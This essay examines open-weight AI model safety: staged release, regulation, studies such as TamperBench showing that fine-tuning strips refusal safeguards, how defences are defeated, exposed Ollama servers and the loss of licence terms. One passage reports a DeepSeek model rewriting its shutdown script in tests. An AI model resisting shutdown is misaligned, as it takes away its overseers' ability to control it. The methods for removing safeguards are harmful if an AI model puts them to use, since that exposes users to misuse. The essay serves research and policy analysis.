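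GLM-5.3's licence adds little protection against misuse. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. Hardware is a more effective barrier for now. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum at 217 GB, far beyond most home computers. But a criminal group could rent large enough machines, and the model's page soon listed 37 compressed versions.

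OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts this permanent control with Z.ai's temporary one. It also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman may be right, but OpenAI competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to look for independent evidence.

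Thinking Machines used marginal risk to justify publishing its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organisations tested them, and the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests to see what an attacker could gain. It found no material risk beyond that of existing open models. Z.ai could not have relied on the same argument, because GLM-5.3 was better at exploiting flaws than the other open models it was compared with. But now that GLM-5.3 is public, the next developer can use it as the baseline to justify publishing an equally capable model.

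For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes to ask whether the model is safe and whether the people who would have to defend against it are ready. Defenders would get early access, followed by hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders, access to the weights for vetted safety researchers and monitored access for the public. The last step would be to release the weights publicly, but the company does not promise that every model will get that far. It also says it has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next step or halt its release. Without such criteria, a staged release can become a fixed delay or a permanent restriction.

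### What restriction costs honest users

A permanent restriction denies people at least some of the four freedoms that a delayed release would eventually give them, and most of the people it affects don't want to attack anyone.

If the most capable models stay on their makers' servers, a few companies decide what everyone else may do with them. A small business that fine-tunes a hosted model has to send its data to the provider. It can also lose the model when the provider changes it or a government intervenes, as happened with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Hospitals that must keep records on their own premises, and users without a reliable internet connection, may be unable to use a hosted model at all.

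Withholding a model's weights also hinders outside research. Thinking Machines points out that people understand how shallow refusal training is only because researchers could study open weights directly. Vetted access preserves some of this work, but the developer chooses whom to admit. It will probably accept a well-known laboratory and may reject a student or a persistent critic of the company.

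Users who cannot get a model from a careful developer may turn to a less careful one. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after its July break-in. Users also have a financial reason to make that choice. At advertised prices, AISI's long hacking test cost about $85 per run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Özcan and colleagues answer that most models could stay fully open, and that developers can help people use the models already available instead of releasing ever more powerful ones. They concede that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Their answer is persuasive for home users, who could not run a model the size of GLM-5.3 anyway, but less persuasive for a hospital or security team that needs the best model available and must control where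 it runs.

### Law and policy

The European Union allows developers to publish powerful models but imposes duties on those who do. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties, which include testing the model against attacks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. Özcan and colleagues explain that, for open models, the code emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to the people who build on the model.

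Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A volunteer who only compresses a model for home users would probably not take on these duties. According to Tse and colleagues, it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

American policy has focused more on where a model comes from. Toh and Jain note that in 2024 a US government agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights but recommended building the capacity to monitor them. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

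Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to keep Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they found that American companies already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as the report's main examples.

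The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company can replace a model with a few changes to its software, whereas a carrier has to send engineers to its masts. Replacing a model is harder if the company has fine-tuned it or does not know which of its products contain it. The chairmen also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Such tests can miss backdoors, but this is true of models from any country.

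The chairmen do not object to open weights themselves. They attribute the spread of Chinese models to cost, customisation, near-frontier performance and the lack of a competitive American open model. They recommend building one. If the United States delayed only its own developers' releases, more American companies would probably choose Chinese models. Delays would protect people better if developers in both countries observed them.

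## Do safeguards in the weights survive modification?

A developer could publish a capable model with much less worry if its safeguards survived modification by others. Otherwise, protection against misuse has to come from the decision whether to release the model or from defences outside it.

The evidence so far indicates that safeguards do not survive modification in models that have only learned to refuse harmful requests. It is still an open question whether they survive in models that never learned the hazardous material.

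### What TamperBench measured

Developers of defences have mostly tested them with their own attacks and scoring, which makes the results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences.

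The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Two were harmless fine-tuning of the kind an ordinary developer might do, six were fine-tuning on harmful material, and one changed the model's internal activity without changing its weights. The team made 40 attempts with different settings for each pair of model and method, about 7,560 in all, and kept the most damaging one for each pair.

An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, some of the worst results would have come from models that the tampering had ruined. One Qwen model, for example, looked very harmful after its general score fell from 59% to 18%, but it would probably have been little help to a criminal.

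To measure harm, an automated judge gave each answer to a forbidden request a score from 0 to 1. The score depended on whether the model complied and on how specific and convincing its answer was. The worst case for a model was its highest score under any of the nine kinds of tampering, and it exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. (One of these, a Mistral model, already scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it, so it had few safeguards to lose.)

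A convincing answer can still be wrong, and the harmfulness score agreed only moderately with three other safety tests. The results are therefore better evidence that the models stopped refusing than that they could help with a real attack.

Larger models did no better in a smaller set of trials. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 0.86 and 0.93, about the same as or higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives.

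### What the added defences achieved

TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, did best among the five defended models. Its worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than that of the same Llama model without a defence. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. This loss of ability may also explain the lower harmfulness score, since a model that is worse at everything will also write less specific and convincing harmful answers.

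Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Most of the defences made little difference to the average score after malicious tampering. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general ability scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but the models still gave harmful answers after tampering.

The defences worked better when the team weakened the attack by shortening the training and mixing only a little harmful material into harmless data. The team also adjusted two of the defences to suit this attack. The table shows harmfulness scores after tampering.

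| Defence and model | Weakened attack, no defence | Weakened attack, with defence | Full attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

A volunteer who fine-tunes a model on text from the internet may include some harmful material without noticing. The weakened attack is closer to this than to deliberate misuse, so these defences might be worth having against accidents even though a determined attacker can defeat them.

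### Why outside tests find less resistance

Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

Part of the difference comes from how people run the tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two defences, RepNoise and TAR, whose developers claimed at the time that it could resist up to 5,000 steps. The paper used only the kinds of attack that the two defences were supposed to withstand, but small changes to the tests could make both fail. Sometimes repeating a test with some randomness in the training was enough. The original RepNoise test had no randomness, so repeating it would have given the same reassuring result every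 time.

An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working. A developer who tests the defence once has a 95% chance of seeing it hold. An attacker who makes 40 attempts, as in TamperBench, has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of breaking it at least once.

Developers may also overlook whole categories of attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that simple, well-known methods raised the share of harmful answers from below 10% in most cases to between 16% and 96%. The defences tested try to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, which does not help much if the model already has the knowledge.

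Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer making a similar claim about a model would state which attackers, tools and budgets it had considered.

### A limit on slowing attackers down

Many defences try to make hostile fine-tuning slow. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, studied how far this can work. They began with a standard result about training. For an idealised problem, the best basic training method is sure to succeed after about this many steps:

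√(2 · L · d² / ε)

- L measures how sharply the model's error curves as the weights change. A high value forces the attacker to make smaller adjustments.
- d is the distance between the released weights and the weights the attacker wants.
- ε (epsilon) is the remaining error that the attacker will accept.

The attacker chooses ε, and the defender can do little about d because a pretrained model is usually close to the weights required for a new task. The defender's remaining option is to change L. The researchers found a way to raise L without noticeably changing the model's answers, and raising it enough made ordinary fine-tuning fail. Ten earlier defences failed in the same comparison when the researchers varied the training settings.

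They then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo their own defence and a broad class of others that work by slowing training. The attack makes the model larger, but the added size grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength. Raising the strength from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the added size.

The proof doesn't rule out defences that work differently, and Rosati and colleagues think that slowing training could still prevent accidents. But their method slows all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind, so a volunteer who wanted to teach the model Welsh would lose the freedom to modify it, while a skilled attacker could get around the defence.

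### Filtered models

TamperBench did not test models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. These models have the strongest published results, resisting up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

Rosati and colleagues included one of the *Deep Ignorance* models in their comparison. At the fastest training speed they tried, that model took about 126 steps to reach 60% on a biology test, while the TAR model took about 66 and an ordinary Llama model took 10. This supports filtering, although the filtered model's different design may explain part of its lead. Its 126 steps are far fewer than the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams trained the models differently and used different measures of success.

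*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, questions why filtered models resist at all, since a model with no information about a subject can still learn it quickly. In the paper's example, a model has one weight, a, and answers every question x with a · x. The correct answer is always x itself, which is either 1 or −1. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it answers 0 every time, which reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its error is ½(a − 1)², so a single training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1 and makes every answer correct.

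Real models are far more complicated, so the researchers also ran an experiment with the *Deep Ignorance* models. Two models with different weights can give identical answers, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, but they may learn at different speeds. The researchers changed the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, then trained it for 293 steps.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered, rewritten |
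|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the training questions | 68.9% | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| Score on new questions | 60.0% | 45.3% | 54.0% |

The filtered model's disadvantage disappeared on the training questions. The researchers could also rewrite the unfiltered model so that it learned more slowly than the filtered one. They suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can rewrite the model.

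That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The rewritten model still scored six points lower on new questions, which matter more to someone who wants usable knowledge, though the results come from only three runs. The experiment was also much shorter than the original, so it cannot show what would happen after 10,000 steps. Still, it shows that a developer cannot infer how long a safeguard will last from the absence of information alone. The paper says that filtering can still be useful.

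### Losing safeguards by accident

Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning also made models more harmful, though usually much less so than malicious tampering. For the undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. With a defence called CRL, the score after harmless fine-tuning fell to 0.26, but the score after malicious tampering stayed at 0.85.

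The damage can be larger. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on just 100 harmless examples. Even with examples chosen to conflict least with the models' safety training, the models then gave harmful answers to more than 52% of dangerous requests.

Checking the training data does not reliably prevent further training from weakening a model's safeguards. A filter can remove openly harmful examples, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that the harmless examples it lets through can still weaken the safeguards. One explanation is that the safeguards depend on a small part of the weights, which unrelated training can easily disturb.

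Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can also change how a model behaves on others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes behaved badly on unrelated questions. This was rare across nine open models, occurring in 0.68% of answers, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Bad medical advice was among the more damaging kinds of training material, so a careless collection of health questions could also affect a model's answers on other subjects.

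Suppose a teacher downloads a tutoring model that a volunteer has fine-tuned on school exercises. The original developer tested the model's safety before it was fine-tuned, and the volunteer may never have repeated those tests. The teacher could give pupils a model that no longer refuses some harmful requests, although neither the teacher nor the volunteer wanted that. A home user who runs a compressed copy of a model faces a similar risk, because compression can also weaken safeguards.

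*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face. An organisation that wants to reuse one must decide whether to accept, reject or try to repair it, often without knowing exactly how its maker trained it.

The person who fine-tuned a model is in the best position to check for damage to its safeguards, and *SafeTune* (2026) offers a software library for measuring and repairing that damage. *SafeTune* tested the repairs only on models fine-tuned by its own developers, so the library may work less well on models fine-tuned by others. Volunteers could at least ask a model the same standard safety questions before and after fine-tuning and publish both sets of results. They have no reason to undo a working repair, as an attacker would.

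### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A developer that expects attackers to remove a model's safeguards can ask how dangerous the model would be without them. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss before OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. In this role, they trained one version to stop refusing requests. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in hacking and, with web access, in biology.

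The modified gpt-oss was compared with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. For biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. On four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it was worse than o3 overall at hacking.

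The modified model did about as well as o3 on further biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. It scored about three to five points higher than an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

OpenAI did not give the competing open models the same hostile training. This makes those models look less dangerous than they could be, so the tests probably overstate how much danger gpt-oss added. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result applies only to models about as strong as gpt-oss. Open models have improved greatly since.

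Few developers publish anything similar. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested what their models could do after someone removed the safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before publication. Thinking Machines has since described comparable work on its Inkling models.

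### Whether the cost deters anyone

Even thousands of training steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues note that this many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An essay on the EA Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost of the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* at about $200.

That might deter a curious teenager, unless someone has already shared a copy without the safeguards. It would hardly deter someone prepared to pay for a laboratory, and according to the essay, even $10,000 probably wouldn't.

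Computing gets cheaper too. If an attacker has a budget B and costs fall by a factor of r each year, a safeguard that has to last t years must now cost at least

B · r^t

to remove. The essay considers a budget of $10,000 and a period of three years. Cheaper hardware alone reduces costs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so removal would have to cost about $27,000 today. If better training methods also continue to reduce costs, the factor is about 4.2 and the figure rises to about $740,000. The second estimate is much less certain, because progress in training methods is uneven and may not make safeguards cheaper to remove at the same rate.

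Removing safeguards may cost more for larger models. From $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters, the cost would have to rise about 137-fold for a 70-billion-parameter model to meet the lower target, which is faster than the square of the model's size. When the essay appeared, its author knew of no published measurements of this relationship. Maiwald and colleagues have since measured it, but only in fairly small protein models.

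Besides computing power, an attacker needs suitable data and enough skill to use it. According to the essay, the skill barrier is weakening because AI agents can increasingly do the engineering. That would leave data as the main obstacle in subjects where it is scarce.

### What would settle the question

The *Deep Ignorance* models and most of those in TamperBench have 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the open models that cause most concern are many times larger. To check whether the results hold for larger models, independent researchers would need to test two versions of a frontier-scale model that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Only a few organisations can afford to train such a pair, so a developer would probably have to provide it.

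The testers should be free to try every main category of tampering, including combinations, and to choose their methods after studying the defence. They should agree in advance on what counts as success. Li and colleagues propose that an attack succeeds only if the model gains the forbidden ability and remains useful for ordinary work, a criterion similar to TamperBench's 10% rule.

They should report how much money, skill and data each attack used, as well as the number of training steps. A step can involve a small model and a few sentences or a huge model and thousands of documents, so the number of steps is a poor guide to who could carry out the attack. A much more informative result would be, for example, that two experienced engineers with $50,000 and only public data failed after three months, or that a novice with an AI agent succeeded in an afternoon.

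## Do safeguards that can be switched off still protect users?

If attackers can remove safeguards from a model's weights, users depend heavily on filters, permissions and warnings, which are even easier to remove. That is acceptable when the person running the system wants these protections. But a filter can't help people who never turned it on or whose copy of the model came without it.

A better default setting may protect users more than a better filter. As an invented example, suppose 60% of models come with a filter, half the people who make derivatives pass it on, and 70% of deployers leave it on. The filter then covers 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21% of the derivatives in use. If it catches 90% of harmful messages where it is running, it stops about 19% of them overall. Raising its accuracy to 99% would increase that to 21%, while persuading 95% of deployers to leave it on would increase it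 to 26%.

### What comes with a model

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, a staged release or a way to trace derivatives. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't report, but deployers can't rely on precautions they don't know about.

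Several of these developers also publish guard models, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. These are separate downloads, so someone who installs Qwen3 has to learn that Qwen3Guard exists, download it and connect it.

Open models released in 2026 vary widely in what they come with. GLM-5.3's only safeguard is its refusal training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a much better documented release, a Swiss model with fully public training data, a list of known limitations, and documents prepared for the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Such documents help careful deployers choose safeguards, but they still have to install the safeguards themselves.

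A model can behave very differently when downloaded than when hosted. In November 2026, Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it did so 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. About a week later, DeepSeek published a policy under which approval to host a model no longer implies approval to release its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports the change.

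Many developers publish little that would help a deployer judge what is missing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of the models had their own published safety result, nine of them by launch. Some of these companies also make closed models, and any of them may have run tests without publishing the results.

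In *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Markovic (2026) describes guidance for organisations to verify where a model came from and then add their own safety controls. A bank with a security team can do that, but a home user mostly gets whatever controls her software turns on by default.

### Servers left open to the internet

A survey of deployers would be the most direct evidence of which safeguards they use. Internet scans provide indirect evidence by finding model servers that strangers can reach.

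Most of these scans look for Ollama, a popular program for running models on your own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer. An owner who wants to use it from her phone can open it to the network by changing a setting, and Ollama doesn't require her to set a password when she does.

Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the search seven months later. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted servers that required no credentials. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports a joint count by the security companies SentinelLABS and Censys. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) gives a figure from the security firm Cyera.

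| Who counted | Date | Ollama servers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 | Found through Shodan |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | About 12,000 | No credentials needed |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | By March 2026 | 175,000 | Reachable from the internet |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Found through the same Shodan search |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Over 300,000 | Reachable from the internet |

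The LeakIX figure is the best guide to how many servers lacked a password, since a server can be reachable and still require one. Only the two Shodan searches are directly comparable. They suggest a 22-fold rise, though insecurestack says part of it probably came from Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. Nobody can turn these counts into a share of users without knowing how many people run Ollama safely.

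The exposed machines are in homes as well as data centres, according to The Mainstream's *Study uncovers massive global exposure of unsecured Ollama AI servers* (2026). A stranger who finds one may be able to use the owner's hardware for free. Of the 175,000 servers, 48% could also call tools, which may let a model run code or fetch live data. The flaw behind Cyera's warning could let an attacker read private data from a server's memory without logging in. LeakIX points out that a password would stop strangers from reaching such flaws, though it wouldn't prevent the flaws themselves.

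These owners had nothing to gain from leaving their machines open, and Cisco found that many didn't realise they had done so. A safeguard can therefore fail even when its user wants it, because the software makes it easy to leave out. Ollama could create a random password whenever someone opens it to the network. Owners who didn't want the password could turn it off, so they would keep all four freedoms.

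### How use restrictions disappear from derivatives

Some developers publish weights under a licence that bans uses such as surveillance or making malware. The licence binds users legally, but the model gives the same answers whether or not they comply. To enforce the licence, the developer has to learn of the misuse, identify the person responsible and find a court with power over them. The threat of enforcement may deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it will hardly deter an anonymous criminal with a private copy.

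Most popular models don't have such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, and about 21% have rules on acceptable use. It argues that the rights granted by Apache 2.0 are too broad to allow limits on downstream use. Apertus 1.5 has both an Apache 2.0 licence and a use policy, and its download page records each person's agreement to the policy. Someone who gets the weights from a friend never sees that page, and it is doubtful whether the policy binds them.

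Restrictions also fade as people build on one another's models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face as they stood in October 2025. They started from 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of fine-tuning, merging, compression and similar changes. The share that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. After h steps it was roughly

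0.5^(h / 1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four. The home user's model may well be two steps from the original, if a volunteer compressed a version that someone else had fine-tuned.

Xu and colleagues stress that they measured what an outsider can learn from public files, and that legal obligations may persist after the evidence of them has gone. By the seventh step, public files were clear enough to judge only 9% of the descendants, so a volunteer who wants to obey the original terms may have no way to find them.

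Licence terms survive better in ordinary software than in fine-tuned models. In a comparison with PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, licence restrictions weakened over the first two steps of the chain from one package to the next, then roughly levelled off. A package normally refers to another by name, so a program can follow the chain and read each licence. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, so whoever does it has to restate the original terms.

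The researchers simulated some remedies, including one in which models automatically inherited their parent's terms. This did not change how far down the chain outsiders could judge the terms unless the hub applied the rule to more than half of the unlabelled models, because many of those have no labelled ancestor. Requiring every publisher to declare terms worked better. But that simulation treated unlabelled models with nothing to inherit as restricted, so the hub would in effect impose limits that no author had chosen.

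The largest loss of licence terms may come when someone builds a model into a product. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub. Licences written specifically for AI, which often ban certain uses, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, 314 dropped its terms. The study could cover only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and the terms of other models may survive more or less often.

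Both studies tracked licence labels, so neither measured how often people lose a filter or a safe setting. Filters are probably lost at least as often as labels, because they too sit outside the weights and each person in the chain has to pass them on. The same is true of repairs, as Tse and colleagues note.

### Models advertised without safeguards

Some people remove safeguards and advertise the result. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "uncensored" or something similar, according to Stokel-Walker. That is well under 1% of the models on the site, but the tags make them easy to find.

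Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, break into them or generate malicious code. It is less clear about models that will answer anything. In early October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models from the same account stayed up, as did models that other accounts advertised for the same purpose. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference in treatment.

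Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusal training, calls that training censorship. He says that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine" and implies nothing about how people will use it. Researchers need models without refusal training to study what safeguards do, and a novelist may want one for lawful adult fiction. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that security teams have similar needs.

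Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering models without them to everyone. His point applies most strongly to people with bad intentions and little skill. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusal works inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn.

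Takedowns have a limited effect on supply, because other copies remain. According to a 2024 report by NTIA, a US government agency, Mistral released one of its own models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central site to police. But a takedown can seriously harm an honest publisher who depends on the hub to be found. If Hugging Face removed every model with weakened refusals, it would be deciding what researchers and adults may run, and it would also penalize volunteers who had weakened a model's refusals by accident.

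A rule based on advertised purpose would be narrower. The hub could remove models that their makers promote for crime, and put a plain label on the rest so that nobody installs one for a child by mistake. The rule works only if the hub applies it to every account and gives its reasons. Criminals would soon learn to write blander descriptions, so the rule would do more to protect users from unpleasant surprises than to keep such models from attackers.

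### When someone else bears the risk

A removable safeguard is easiest to defend when the person who can remove it is also the one it protects. With open models, these are often different people. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* describes how one organisation may create a model, another host it, a third fine-tune it and a fourth build it into a product. The person who talks to the model may control none of these steps.

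A parent who sets up a model for a child has good reason to leave the filter on, but the child may want it off, so the safeguard needs a lock that only the parent can open. A company that runs a chatbot for customers has less reason to keep a filter on, because it costs money and sometimes blocks a sale, while a customer who gets dangerous medical advice bears most of the harm. Employees are also exposed if their employer removes a privacy filter from the office agent and reads what they asked it.

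The freedom to modify the system does little to protect customers and employees, because it belongs to the deployer. They need duties that the deployer can't switch off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models should bear a proportionate share of legal responsibility for foreseeable harm, and points to the EU's revised rules on product liability, which already cover software. Attestation could also help by letting a customer's device check that a service is running the promised filter. The company could still change its software, but not secretly.

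### Who holds the key

The question of locks has come up before in free software. The video recorders that TiVo sold in the 2000s ran Linux, which anyone may modify, and TiVo published its changes to the code. But the recorders checked the software's signature and would not run versions that their owners had altered. The Free Software Foundation responded in 2007 with version 3 of its General Public License, GPLv3. Under this license, a company that sells a consumer device containing GPLv3 software must give the buyer whatever is needed to install and run a modified version, including any keys.

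GPLv3 lets a maker ship a device that rejects unsigned software, which protects the owner from malware, as long as the owner can get past the lock. It also lets a network refuse a modified device that seriously disrupts it. Its rule on locks doesn't cover products sold only for business use, or devices whose software nobody can replace, including the maker. Linux stayed on version 2, so many devices that run it were never covered. Apache 2.0 and MIT have no such rule either, so a vendor could put most popular open models into a device that only the vendor can change.

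The table applies both kinds of lock to AI safeguards.

| Person at risk | The device's owner holds the key | The vendor holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Home user | She can correct a filter that blocks her work, or turn it off by mistake | She is safer from her own mistakes but has to accept the vendor's rules |
| Child | The parent can adjust it to the child's age, if the parent takes the trouble | It works even if the parent is careless, but the vendor decides what suits the child |
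| Employee or customer | The company can remove it | The company can't remove it, unless it switches to another product |
| Stranger | It gives no protection from a malicious owner | It helps until somebody breaks the lock or uses another model |

An owner-held lock suits the first two rows best. The vendor can turn the safeguard on before the device leaves the factory, and a password can stop the child, an intruder and the agent itself from turning it off. Schoen's Owner Override followed the same principle. A vendor-held lock is easier to justify in the last two rows, but it gives one company power over every owner in order to restrain a few of them.

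Governments may also want to control these safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours controls in AI chips over restrictions on weights, but warns that states could use such controls for censorship or political repression. It would require several countries to agree before anyone activated them, along with public logs, independent audits and an expiry date. Even if these demanding conditions were met, a home user still could not override the controls.

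### Testing default settings

Most safety scores don't measure whether a default protects users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for instance, introduced an index that combines five tests of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index can help a deployer choose a model, but a product built on a high-scoring model could still leak its users' bank statements.

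Trials of default settings would give a more direct answer. The maker of a program for running agents at home could randomly assign new users who agree to take part to one of three versions. The first would have filters and permission limits turned on, the second would have them turned off, and the third would make each person choose during installation. Anyone could change the settings later. After six months, the researchers would count harms such as leaked files, mistaken payments and scam losses, as well as useful tasks that the safeguards had blocked.

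Researchers should compare everyone assigned to each version, including people who changed the settings. If they compared only people who kept the filter on with those who didn't, the filter might look better than it is, because careful users may be more likely to keep it on.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large, because serious harm is probably rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

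7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares harmed under two defaults. If 1% of users come to harm with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on, that is about 4,700 people per group. A popular program could recruit that many, though a volunteer project might struggle to follow them for six months.

Passwords would be easier to test. If Ollama began requiring a password whenever an owner opened it to the network, researchers could scan the same addresses in the same way before and after the change. They would also need to check how many owners had turned the password off, and whether break-ins had fallen along with the number of open servers.

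## Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

Filters, file scanners and sandboxes all have flaws, and users are safer if a defender finds the flaws before an attacker does. Supporters of openness think this is more likely when anyone can examine a system. Critics reply that attackers can examine it too.

### The case that openness protects

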